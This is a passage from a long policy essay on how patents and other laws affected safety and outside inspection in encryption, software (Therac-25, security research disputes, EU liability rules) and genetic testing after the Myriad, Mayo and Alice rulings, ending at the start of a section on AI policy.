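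The long period of little use may also have reduced scrutiny. Rogaway published a second version of OCB in 2004, and an international standards body adopted it in 2009. Researchers found a serious flaw in it only in 2018. The original and final versions do not have this flaw. More people might have studied the second version if major products had depended on it.

### The Kyber licenses

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, with "a strong preference" for methods that people could use for free, because it said free availability had helped people adopt earlier standards. For key exchange it chose Kyber, which hides a secret in equations containing small random errors.

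Kyber's designers were not selling licenses, but two outside parties held patents that might cover it. The cryptographer Jintai Ding held one, and the French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges held the other. The patent law firm Keltie challenged the French patent in Europe and lost, then withdrew its appeal in October 2021. Bernstein, who had worked on competing designs, proposed in *Patent update* that NIST delay standardizing Kyber and similar methods until both patents expired in 2033. Lyubashevsky and Stehlé, two of Kyber's designers, argued that the French patent did not cover Kyber and that CNRS had contradicted its own claim during the European case.

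NIST bought licenses instead. Bernstein's *patent timeline* shows that an internal draft had named Kyber by March 2022 and that NIST announced the choice in July, after blaming a delay on legal and procedural steps. So the patents held up the announcement by about four months. CNRS dates its agreement to July 5, and NIST said in November that it had signed both license agreements.

Under the terms NIST published, the patent owners charge nothing and agree not to enforce the patents against anyone who implements Kyber as NIST specifies it, commercially or not. NIST paid at least one owner an undisclosed amount. The agreement covering Ding's patent excludes modified versions of Kyber. The exclusion helps keep products compatible, but an engineer who changed Kyber to fix a weakness would lose the agreement's protection until NIST changed the standard.

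The licenses have not ended the dispute over patents on Kyber. Yunlei Zhao, a Chinese cryptographer, claimed in May 2022 that his own patents covered Kyber, and said he wanted credit rather than money. In his timeline, Bernstein asks whether NIST ever evaluated this claim and why it has not published the complete licenses. In March 2026 Josefsson (2026), a free-software developer, filed a notice with the IETF that lists the licensed patents as relevant to its drafts for using Kyber in TLS, SSH and other protocols. He doesn't say in the notice that anyone plans to sue.

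None of this seems to have slowed adoption much. Google had already turned on a version of Kyber in Chrome when NIST published the final standard in August 2024. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web, used key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The licenses were not the only reason. A few companies now control most browsers and servers and can update them automatically. Companies also had a reason to hurry, because spies can record traffic today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer.

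### The case for patents, and Volvo's seat belt

RSA Security argued that its patent had helped to create an industry. When it gave up the patent two weeks early, RSA Security (2000) said in a press release that more than 800 companies had used its products, and pointed to the technical standards it had written. The company also offered prizes for breaking RSA keys of various sizes, which helped engineers judge how long a key had to be. Its argument is fair for the early years, when few companies wanted encryption and somebody had to write reliable code and persuade them to buy it. The argument is weaker for the late 1990s, when demand was growing quickly and free versions of the code already existed abroad.

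EIP suggests that cryptography might adopt the system used in telecommunications, where patent owners promise licenses on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Rogaway made the Wi-Fi group such a promise in 2001, but the group still avoided his patents. Even a small fee is difficult for free software, whose authors often can't count the copies. Royalty-free promises work better if they cover every relevant owner and have few conditions. ISARA, a Canadian security company, has promised not to enforce its patents against NIST's new standards, but its *NIST Grant* excludes companies that do not make the same promise in return.

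The best-known example of an owner opening a safety patent to others is Volvo's three-point seat belt. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a belt that crosses the lap and chest and fastens at one point beside the hip. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and, in the usual account, let every other carmaker use the patent for free. The dates and the patent are well documented, but the story of free licensing relies heavily on Volvo's own later accounts. Two Americans had already received a patent for a different three-point belt in 1955.

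Opening the seat belt patent did not lead most drivers to wear belts. The United States began to require shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars in 1968, and American carmakers at first often fitted them separately from the lap belt. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt, and use rose after states began to require it in 1984. A seat belt can protect a driver whatever other carmakers do, but encryption works only if both ends support the same method. A patent that deters one large company or free software project from using a method can therefore keep everyone who communicates with its users from using that method with them.

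## Who may inspect software, and who pays when it fails

Engineers could argue about encryption patents because the methods were public. Outsiders cannot read the code of most other software. Companies closed their code before courts generally accepted software patents, relying on copyright, trade secrets and contracts. Most disputes over who may look for flaws have also arisen from those laws and from computer crime law.

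### How companies closed their source code

In the 1960s IBM supplied programs with its computers at no extra charge, often including the source code, and customers fixed and exchanged them through user groups. In 1969, under antitrust pressure, it announced that it would price much of its software separately. A market in programs grew, and sellers now had a product to protect. In 1983 IBM said it would ship new products only as object code, the version that machines run and people can hardly read, and its user groups protested. AT&T had licensed the source code of its Unix operating system cheaply to universities, but its 1979 license barred lecturers from teaching the code, so students passed around photocopies of an Australian lecturer's commentary on it.

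The Supreme Court's early rejections of software patents may have encouraged this secrecy. Copyright did not discourage it, because a company could claim copyright without publishing its source code. In the December 1980 statute that contained the Bayh-Dole Act, Congress confirmed that copyright covers computer programs.

Companies kept their code closed when patents became easier to get in the 1990s, and patent law did not require them to publish it. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), the Federal Circuit held that describing what a program does normally satisfies the duty to disclose the best way of carrying out an invention. An applicant could therefore patent a software method and keep the code secret.

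Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, objected to closed code after his laboratory could not get the source code for a Xerox printer that kept jamming. In 1983 he announced a project to write a free operating system, and in 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation. Its General Public License, first issued in 1989, lets anyone run, study, change and share a program. The license uses copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source code on the same terms.

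Patents were a harder problem for free software, because a programmer can infringe a patent without copying anything. Stallman helped found the League for Programming Freedom, which campaigned against software patents from around 1990. Under the 1991 version of the license, anyone who could not distribute a program free of patent royalties could not distribute it at all. In 2005, after a long campaign by free software supporters, the European Parliament rejected a directive on software patents by 648 votes to 14. Some large companies had also turned against it, fearing amendments that would narrow their rights.

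Stallman mainly wanted people to be free to share and change programs. Open code is not necessarily safer. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers running OpenSSL, a free encryption library. The faulty code had been public for two years, but few people were paid to check it. Once somebody found the flaw, outsiders could examine it and confirm the repair because the code was open.

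### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. The main account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on public documents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL wrote and tested the software is incomplete.

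The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if it reached a patient without the target and filter in the way.

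At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The machine then fired the X-ray beam with the turntable set for electrons. The screen showed "Malfunction 54," which the manual did not usefully explain. The operator was used to harmless error messages and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again. The patient should have absorbed 180 rads of radiation but absorbed an estimated 16,500 to 25,000.

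The January 1987 accident at Yakima, Washington, involved a different error. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check.

AECL had reused software from earlier machines but left out the independent hardware that had protected patients from the software's errors. After the Texas accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same editing error in the older Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses. Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on software errors and poor engineering practice.

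AECL also handled the reports badly. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, it blamed a switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure. It modified the machine and claimed it was now at least 100,000 times safer. That winter, the Yakima hospital reported an earlier injury, and AECL replied that neither the machine nor the operator could have caused it. The first injured patient, Katie Yarborough, had sued by then. In *Fatal Dose*, a magazine article republished by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, her lawyer recalled that AECL gave him little information and settled when he tried to question its staff under oath. Yet Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, said that after the March accident AECL told him it knew of no other overdoses.

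A second patient at Tyler received an overdose three weeks later. Hager and the operator then found they could reproduce the error by editing the screen quickly. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986. AECL's later repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing.

Patents had no part in this, since Hager was testing his own hospital's machine and didn't need a patent owner's permission as the corn scientists did. Even with the source code, a hospital physicist might not have spotted an error that depended on typing speed. Better reporting would have helped more than access to the code. The FDA required manufacturers to report serious injuries, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress changed the law in 1990, so the FDA relied heavily on a company that did not believe the reports.

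### Disclaimers and financial losses

Yarborough could sue because the machine had injured her. In most software failures, people lose money, time or data, and American law makes those losses hard to recover. A sale of goods normally includes an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, but a seller can disclaim that promise in writing. Software licenses typically disclaim it and limit any damages to the price paid. Customers usually cannot avoid these terms by suing for negligence, because courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract.

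*M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000) shows that license terms can protect a seller even when it knew about an error. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for a hospital project, and an error made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the problem and had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the license terms, so Mortenson could not recover the loss.

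Disclaimers protect software companies less when somebody is hurt. Under the commercial code adopted by nearly every American state, courts presume that a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. Software companies therefore had much more reason to prevent physical injuries than to prevent crashes or break-ins. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that competition further weakened the incentive to prevent crashes and break-ins, because a company that releases a program early can win the market and fix the program later.

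Free software licenses also disclaim liability, with better reason, since many of the programmers are unpaid. Liability for every loss could drive small companies out of the market, and customers sometimes cause failures by installing programs badly. But companies that charge for software and control its updates could have accepted more responsibility. Sellers already used disclaimers in the 1980s, when few of them held software patents, so patents did not create this arrangement.

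### The HID patent threat

In 2007 Chris Paget, research director at the security company IOActive, planned a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Washington on a homemade device for cloning HID Global's electronic door cards. According to *BlackHat Presenters Threatened with Patent Suit for Exposing RFID Vulnerabilities* (Ozer, 2007), HID sent IOActive a letter that cited two patents and warned that the talk would expose IOActive to "further liability for infringement." Ozer worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which took up IOActive's case.

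HID Global (2007) denied making a threat. It said it had "simply informed" IOActive of its patents, had never asked anyone to cancel the talk, and was surprised by the decision to cancel it. This is hard to reconcile with its letter, which a small company could reasonably read as a threat. A blog post, *HIDing At Blackhat*, quotes HID as writing that it might have "no recourse but to pursue all available remedies" and that it could not promise not to sue.

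Paget gave half of the talk without mentioning HID. eWeek, a trade magazine, reported that the organizers had removed the related pages from the conference manual. At a later conference, Paget (2007), in *RFID for Beginners++*, cited the cost of patent lawyers and did not release the device's circuit diagrams or code. But HID had withheld little from a determined thief, because the slides linked to someone else's design for a cloner and to technical documents, and Paget estimated in them that a reader who knew basic electronics could build one in a week or a month.

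The lawyer Jennifer Granick (2007), in *Patently Bad Move Gags Critics*, thought HID's claim was arguable but very weak. Building and using a card reader might infringe, but the damages would be roughly the license fee for one device. HID also said it could discourage people from helping others to infringe, and a talk containing instructions could count as such help. The lack of a general research exemption made the claim harder to dismiss, and a company that can't afford to defend itself has to take even a weak claim seriously.

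HID's threat is the clearest case of a patent owner discouraging someone from publishing a security flaw. But Granick describes HID's patents as covering card readers, which are machines. Inventors could patent machines long before 1980, so HID could probably have made the same threat even if eligibility had never expanded.

### Copyright, secrecy and computer crime

Two years earlier, Cisco had used other laws against Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS). Lynn had found a way to take control of Cisco routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, and planned to explain it at the Black Hat security conference. Cisco and ISS objected, and workers cut his slides out of the conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference for copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets, among other claims.

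The parties settled within a day or so. According to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005), Lynn and the organizers accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the presentation further. In *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw and said he had relied on illegally obtained information.

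Cisco had a reasonable point about the risk of giving attackers technical details while many routers still ran old software. But according to a defense of Lynn on Black Hat's site, customers had updated thousands of routers because of his talk. That claim came from his supporters, though the publicity probably did make some customers act. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the workings of a router on open sale could be a trade secret, and Princeton CITP regretted that the claim went untested.

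Owners of other products used similar laws against researchers.

| Years | Dispute | Main legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Recording industry and Edward Felten of Princeton, over flaws in music copy protection | Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Felten withdrew a paper, sued, and presented it months later |
| 2008 | Boston's transit agency and three MIT students, over flaws in its fare cards | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A judge blocked the talk for ten days, but attendees already had the slides |
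| 2008 | The chip maker NXP and Radboud University, over a widely used access card | Copyright, among other claims | A Dutch court let the researchers publish |
| 2013–2015 | Volkswagen and university researchers, over a chip meant to prevent car theft | Breach of confidence | An English court blocked the paper; it came out two years later without one sentence |

These cases leave out researchers who gave up quietly, so they cannot show how rare patent threats are. But each dispute was about access to information or a computer, which copyright, confidentiality and computer crime law cover more directly than patent law does. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was especially useful to manufacturers because it generally bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in machines.

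The Volkswagen emissions scandal showed why such locks can matter for health. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption that would let outsiders examine car software, partly because owners might alter their engines and pollute more. Two months later it announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to control emissions fully only during tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the cheating without the code, by measuring exhaust on the road. Access to the code might have made the cheating easier to find, although the software was complicated and few people would have known what to look for.

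### How disclosure became normal

In 1988, after a program spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, the US government funded a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers reported flaws to the center, which warned manufacturers privately. Many researchers complained that companies then did nothing, and from 1993 they published flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq, hoping to force repairs. Companies objected that this helped attackers.

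Under the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, security researchers tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish it after a repair or a deadline. The Carnegie Mellon center set a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's security team chose 90 days in 2014. Such deadlines work partly because publication is a credible threat. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment, which supports security researchers' complaint about private reports. The study also found that open-source suppliers repaired flaws faster than closed-source ones, though this may reflect differences between the products.

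In 1995, Netscape started paying people who reported flaws in its web browser. Google followed in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013, and a Defense Department trial in 2016 found 138 valid flaws. These bug bounties gave researchers a legal way to earn money and companies a reason to welcome reports. But some programs require participants to keep their findings secret, so a company can pay researchers not to disclose flaws instead of threatening to sue them.

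Patents contributed almost nothing to these norms. In 2007 a start-up called Intellectual Weapons proposed patenting fixes for newly found software flaws and charging the manufacturer to use them. The plan would have given researchers a reason to withhold a fix until lawyers had filed the patent application, but it does not seem to have caught on.

Legal protection came later and is still incomplete. In 2015 the Library of Congress exempted some good-faith security research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It has since broadened the exemption but must renew it every three years. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the computer crime law in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to use. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under that law. None of these changes protects a researcher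 from a patent suit. Private companies can also still sue under the computer crime law, so their published promises not to do so are important.

### The European rules of 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) changes who pays when software fails. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The directive counts software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it online, but it treats source code alone as information. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

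The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) describes a directive that lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property, and lost data that they do not use professionally. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can lower the burden of proof if meeting it would be excessively difficult. These provisions would have helped Yarborough's lawyer. The directive would not have helped Mortenson, because it covers only individuals and, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), excludes purely financial losses.

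A company can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update. Germany passed its law in October, but as of December 4 Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) expects that courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation, so the effect on how careful companies are is still unknown. The Commission had also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

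Since September 11, 2026, a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty also applies to severe security incidents and to products already on the market. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

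The reports go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the public does not automatically see them. As with the FDA's reports on gene therapy, officials may notice a pattern that users cannot. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so it would not have required HID or Cisco to report a flaw merely because a researcher had demonstrated it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, which will make a voluntary norm a legal requirement. The reporting system does not yet accept voluntary reports of other flaws or near misses, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

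### Patents compared with other law

The timing suggests that patents were not the main cause of software's weak safety norms. Companies kept their code closed and disclaimed liability before software patents became common, and they continued to do so after patents gave them another form of protection. Researchers won their main legal victories through changes to copyright and computer crime law, which would have made much less difference if patents had been the main obstacle.

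Patents could still have discouraged openness indirectly. Publishing source code makes it easier for patent owners to find infringement, and some hardware makers have cited this risk as a reason to keep their code closed. The effect is hard to test because these companies usually have other reasons for secrecy, including fear of being copied. Patent owners can also make a precaution expensive or unavailable, as happened with encryption.

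Other laws therefore did more than patent law to shape safety norms in software. Copyright and trade secrecy affected who could inspect a program, contract law affected who paid for its failures, and computer crime law affected what researchers dared to publish. Except in encryption, expanding patent eligibility seems to have changed precautions very little. Burger's prediction that patents would affect only the pace of research holds up better for software than for biotechnology, largely because software companies already had other ways to keep outsiders from inspecting their programs.

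## What happened when eligibility was narrowed

Between 2012 and 2014 the Supreme Court made many genetic tests and much software ineligible for patents. If patents had kept outsiders from checking products, checking should have become easier afterward. This happened almost at once with BRCA testing, although cheaper DNA sequencing also helped. The evidence on software is more mixed, and none of it measures whether programs became safer.

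### BRCA tests after June 13, 2013

The Court announced its *Myriad* decision shortly after 10:30 a.m. on June 13, 2013. By noon, according to Cook-Deegan and colleagues, Ambry Genetics and Gene by Gene had announced that they would sell BRCA tests. The biotechnology magazine GEN (2013) reported that Gene by Gene's price was $995, which was about a quarter of Myriad's. This quick response is strong evidence that the patents had kept these companies out, because nothing else about BRCA testing changed that morning.

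Myriad sued Ambry and Gene by Gene in July 2013. The Court had ruled on isolated DNA, but Myriad still had claims to screening methods and to the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to copy a gene. By March 2014 Gene by Gene had settled, but Myriad was also in litigation with LabCorp, Quest Diagnostics, GeneDx and Invitae, according to Pharmacogenomics Reporter (2014). Ambry kept selling its test, and that month a federal judge refused to order it to stop while the case continued. In December 2014 the Federal Circuit held that the claims it reviewed were invalid, and more companies settled. PBS reported that Myriad had promised not to sue them over the remaining patents in the litigation. The last of these suits had ended by February 2015.

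Before the ruling, laboratories that tested many cancer genes at once left out BRCA1 and BRCA2, so a patient who wanted a complete answer also had to take Myriad's test. *Utilization of multigene panels in hereditary cancer predisposition testing*, a study of more than 2,000 patients, notes that including the two genes did not increase the panels' cost. By September 2013, Ambry listed a 16-gene breast cancer panel at $4,120, about what Myriad charged for two genes. The number of panels that included BRCA grew more than tenfold between January 2014 and March 2018. By May 2022, 43 companies were selling 211 panels for inherited breast and gynecological cancers.

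Cheaper sequencing would have encouraged panels whatever the Court decided. The cost of reading a whole human genome fell from about $12 million in 2006 to about $1,200 in 2015. The medical director of one laboratory told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, "We were going to do it anyway," but admitted that entering the market would have been expensive and probably meant lawsuits. The researchers also found 3,317 patents whose claims named at least one of 27 genes that the leading laboratories all test, but they could not say how many of these a panel would infringe. The rulings most likely brought panels to patients sooner and at lower cost.

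### What the new tests did for checking

After the ruling, patients could get a second opinion from another laboratory. Studies have documented the number of tests, their prices and the genes they covered well, but none measured errors before and after the ruling, so it is an inference that patients received fewer wrong results.

The new tests also varied in quality. *Clinical testing of BRCA1 and BRCA2* describes a 2013 survey of 13 American laboratories, which found that they differed widely in the mutations they could detect, including the large rearrangements that Myriad's test had once missed. This partly supports the argument that one or two laboratories can keep standards more consistent. But doctors could now learn about such differences and choose another laboratory.

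Regulators did little to make the tests' quality more consistent. The federal government certified the laboratories but did not approve individual tests. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 that would have extended its review to such tests, but a federal court struck it down in 2025.

Testing more genes also produced more uncertain results. *Outcomes of Retesting in Patients with Previously Uninformative Cancer Genetics Evaluations* lists uncertain results among the early worries about gene panels, along with doubts about what doctors should do with the findings. By 2021 Medicare's spending on genetic tests had risen so much that the health department's inspector general warned of billing scams and unnecessary testing.

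### Sharing data to catch up with Myriad

Myriad's rivals had tests but lacked its records of which BRCA variants cause cancer. None of them could match its private database on its own, so they had a commercial reason to pool what they found. Ambry, GeneDx, Invitae and Color contributed to public databases, and the much larger Quest and LabCorp contributed some of their data. Cook-Deegan and colleagues think Myriad's secrecy encouraged its competitors to share data.

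Before the ruling, scientists had already begun organizing to share genetic data. About 50 scientists and others from eight countries met in January 2013 to plan the effort, and NIH set up ClinVar, its public database of variants, before the Court decided the case. The ruling mattered because many more laboratories then had BRCA results to contribute. BRCA Exchange, a project based at the University of California, Santa Cruz, combined data from around the world. Its first release, in October 2016, listed 11,923 variants, fewer than Myriad had. By March 2024 the project listed 72,467.

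This growth reflects cheaper sequencing as well as the ruling, and the effect of a listed variant may still be unknown. But BRCA Exchange made outside checking easier by putting the records in one place. In 2015, most rare BRCA variants appeared in only one of the five main databases, some of which required a subscription.

Myriad continued to withhold most of its data. Doctors who used its online system had to agree not to share the data without permission. As Robert Cook-Deegan said in *Our Shared Code*, "Databases and trade secrets" don't "expire like patents do." The ruling ended Myriad's control over who could test patients, but it did not give others access to what Myriad had learned from testing them.

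### Investment in diagnostics after *Mayo*

*Mayo* probably harmed developers of new tests more than *Myriad* did, because it applied to diagnostic methods in general. In 2015 the Federal Circuit relied on *Mayo* to invalidate a patent on a test that finds fetal abnormalities from DNA in the mother's blood and so spares her a more invasive procedure. It later invalidated patents on tests for tuberculosis and for the risk of heart disease. A start-up that has to pay for clinical studies might reasonably worry that a rival would use the results for free.

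Sasha Hoyt compared venture capital investment in diagnostics with investment in other industries before and after *Mayo*, and estimated that investors put nearly $9.3 billion less into diagnostics in the four years after the ruling than they otherwise would have. This method attributes to *Mayo* the effects of anything else that affected only diagnostics in those years. In January 2013 insurers began to pay for genetic tests according to the gene or disease involved instead of the number of DNA segments read, which gave companies less control over prices. In 2014 Congress changed how Medicare set its rates, and the FDA proposed to regulate more tests. The blood-testing company Theranos began to collapse in October 2015 amid reports that its technology did not work. Hoyt's figure probably overstates the effect of *Mayo*, though the ruling may have caused some of the decline.

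Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, used a draft of Hoyt's paper to blame the Supreme Court for the shortage of Covid tests in 2020. His claim goes well beyond the evidence. The early shortage had more immediate causes, including faulty test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

David Taylor surveyed 475 investors and concluded that patent eligibility was an important reason for hesitating to invest in biotechnology, medical devices and drugs, though not always the most important one. Investors know their own reasons better than an outsider does, so the survey is fair evidence that eligibility matters to them, but it is poor evidence of how much money they withheld. An investor loses nothing by telling a researcher that weaker patents discourage investment, and stands to gain if Congress strengthens them. People asked about one factor also tend to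 give it more weight than they would when choosing between real companies.

Arti Rai, Colleen Chien and Jessica Clark used Patent Office records, which avoid this problem. After *Mayo*, diagnostic patents took longer to get, more applications failed, and the main claims grew longer, which usually means they were narrower. Small companies applied less often, but overall patenting in diagnostics did not fall. These findings match the investors' view on one point, that the rulings were hardest on small companies.

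Cook-Deegan and colleagues cite the number of genetic tests on the American market as evidence against a general decline. It rose from over 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000. Many of these tests were probably close copies of one another, and the totals do not show how many tests investors would have funded under the old law. Most of the growth came from established companies and hospital laboratories, which did not need venture capital. Some evidence also favors exclusive rights. Lori Pressman studied NIH and university licenses and found that exclusive ones tended to earn revenue sooner, although companies may have sought exclusive rights to the inventions closest to market.

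### Software companies after *Alice*

*Alice* affected far more patents than *Mayo* or *Myriad*. In the three years after the ruling, examiners cited it in rejecting more than 33,000 applications that companies had filed before it. The largest study of what the affected companies did next is *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers first had to identify which existing patents were no longer likely to hold up, since courts had examined only a few. They trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected under *Alice* and on similar ones that the Patent Office had granted. The model estimated the chance that each of 642,678 older patents would fail in court and rated 111,420 of them (17%) as likely to fail. To measure a company's exposure, the researchers multiplied each patent's estimated value by its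 chance of failing, added up the results and divided the sum by the company's sales.

In a test on 30,000 applications, a third of which were rejected, the model predicted the outcome correctly about 80% of the time. Always predicting a grant would have been correct 67% of the time, so the exposure scores are informative but rough.

The study covers 3,402 public companies, of which 1,020 held affected patents and the rest were their competitors. It compares 2011–13 with 2015–17 and groups companies by whether their assets were above or below the median for their competitors. The table shows the estimated changes for a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

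| Outcome | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | Fell 68% | Fell 51% |
| Research spending relative to sales | Rose 93% | No significant change |
| Operating margin | Fell 30.9 percentage points | No significant change |
| Market value relative to book value | Fell 13% | No significant change |
| Venture funding for similar start-ups, relative to the company's sales | Rose 105% | Rose less |
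| Mentions of nondisclosure agreements in annual reports | Rose 45.6% | No significant change |
| Patent suits against the company | Rose slightly in some versions | Fell |

When the researchers weighted patents by citations instead of estimated market value, the rise in smaller companies' research spending was 56%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The rise is evidence against the claim that companies stop doing research when they lose patents. It also fits Bessen and Hunt's finding that companies shifting toward software patents in the 1990s spent relatively less on research. Acikalin and colleagues think the smaller companies were trying to replace the protection they had lost, and their falling margins suggest that many were under pressure. The larger companies gained from fewer lawsuits and bought fewer companies that held patents.

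Findings differ on how *Alice* affected start-up funding. *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship* (Lamberova and Ananyev, 2024) found that software start-ups raised less venture capital after the decision, mainly in later rounds, and that fewer were acquired. But more went public and fewer closed, perhaps because they could defend themselves better against patent suits. A study by Hicks, summarized by the patent data service PatentsView, found no evidence that early-stage investment fell. *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing* (Helmers and Love, 2025) found that, among start-ups with patents, those more exposed to *Alice* did no better or worse than the others.

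These results are partly compatible, because Lamberova and Ananyev found the decline in later rounds. They also treated whole categories of business as exposed, while Helmers and Love compared individual companies. Together, the studies do not support the prediction that software investment would collapse without patents, and they give reason for caution about investor surveys, at least outside medicine.

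### More secrecy and more open source

Acikalin and colleagues interpret the increase in nondisclosure agreements as a shift from patents to secrecy. They counted paragraphs that mentioned the agreements, not the agreements themselves, so part of the increase may reflect companies describing existing practices in more detail. However, mentions rose only among the smaller companies, which had lost the most.

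Lawsuits also suggest a shift toward trade secrecy. Risch (2022), in *From Patents to Secrets*, found that companies with products or services and software patents became 50% more likely to add a trade secret claim to their patent suits after eligibility was narrowed, while other plaintiffs did not. A 2016 law letting companies bring trade secret claims in federal court is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But a company may have had the secret all along and raised it in court only because its patent had become weaker. Company lawyers also told Managing IP's *Alice five years on* that they relied more on trade secrets, though their accounts don't show how many companies did so.

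Using data from 2010 to 2018, Lin and Rai (2024) found in *The Scope of Software Patent Protection in the Digital Age* that narrower patent protection was associated with more open-source activity and higher sales among software companies. Companies that already held many software patents increased their open-source work the most. One likely reason is that publishing code became less risky once other companies' patents were weaker. Companies with many patents may also have had less to lose by publishing methods they could no longer protect.

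These findings are consistent, because a company can publish the general-purpose code it wants other programmers to improve and keep secret the part customers pay for. *Alice* probably encouraged both, but nobody has measured whether outsiders could inspect more of the code that matters for safety afterward.

The claim that narrower eligibility made outside checking harder rests mostly on inference. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that *Alice* essentially ended patent protection for programs like COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and so gave its maker, Northpointe, little reason to disclose its methods in a patent application. This is plausible, but a patent would not have required Northpointe to publish its source code, and courts were using COMPAS before *Alice*. In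 2016, journalists at ProPublica tested the program without the code by comparing its scores for thousands of people in Florida with their later arrests.

*Alice* may also have made some precautions easier to adopt, since examiners rejected more applications in cryptography and computer security after the ruling. Fewer new patents in those fields should mean fewer cases like OCB, a good encryption method that engineers avoided because it was patented. But none of the studies of *Alice* described here measured security flaws, break-ins or how long companies took to fix their products. They also do not show whether employees who signed nondisclosure agreements became less willing to report hazards. The 2016 trade secrets law protects people who report a suspected crime to the government in confidence, but not those who warn the public.

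## AI policy argued as competition between nations

The Supreme Court's rulings of 2010 to 2014 still limit what companies can patent in software and diagnostics, but Congress is considering a bill that would remove many of those limits. Its supporters argue that the United States needs wider patent eligibility to stay ahead of China, especially in AI. In the 1980s federal officials made a similar argument about Japan when they defended light regulation of biotechnology. The leading AI companies seem to depend very little on patents, so the history of secrecy, contracts and lobbying is a better guide to AI than the history of patents.

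### The Action Plan and the 2021 commission

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which cites an earlier executive order calling for America to "retain dominance in this global race" (White House, 2025). The plan consists of nonbinding goals, according to *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The White House directed agencies to remove regulations that might slow AI development and to issue permits for data centers faster. But AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists support for evaluating models, for biosecurity, and for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The White House therefore included safety research in its strategy for winning the race, while treating regulation as a risk to that strategy.

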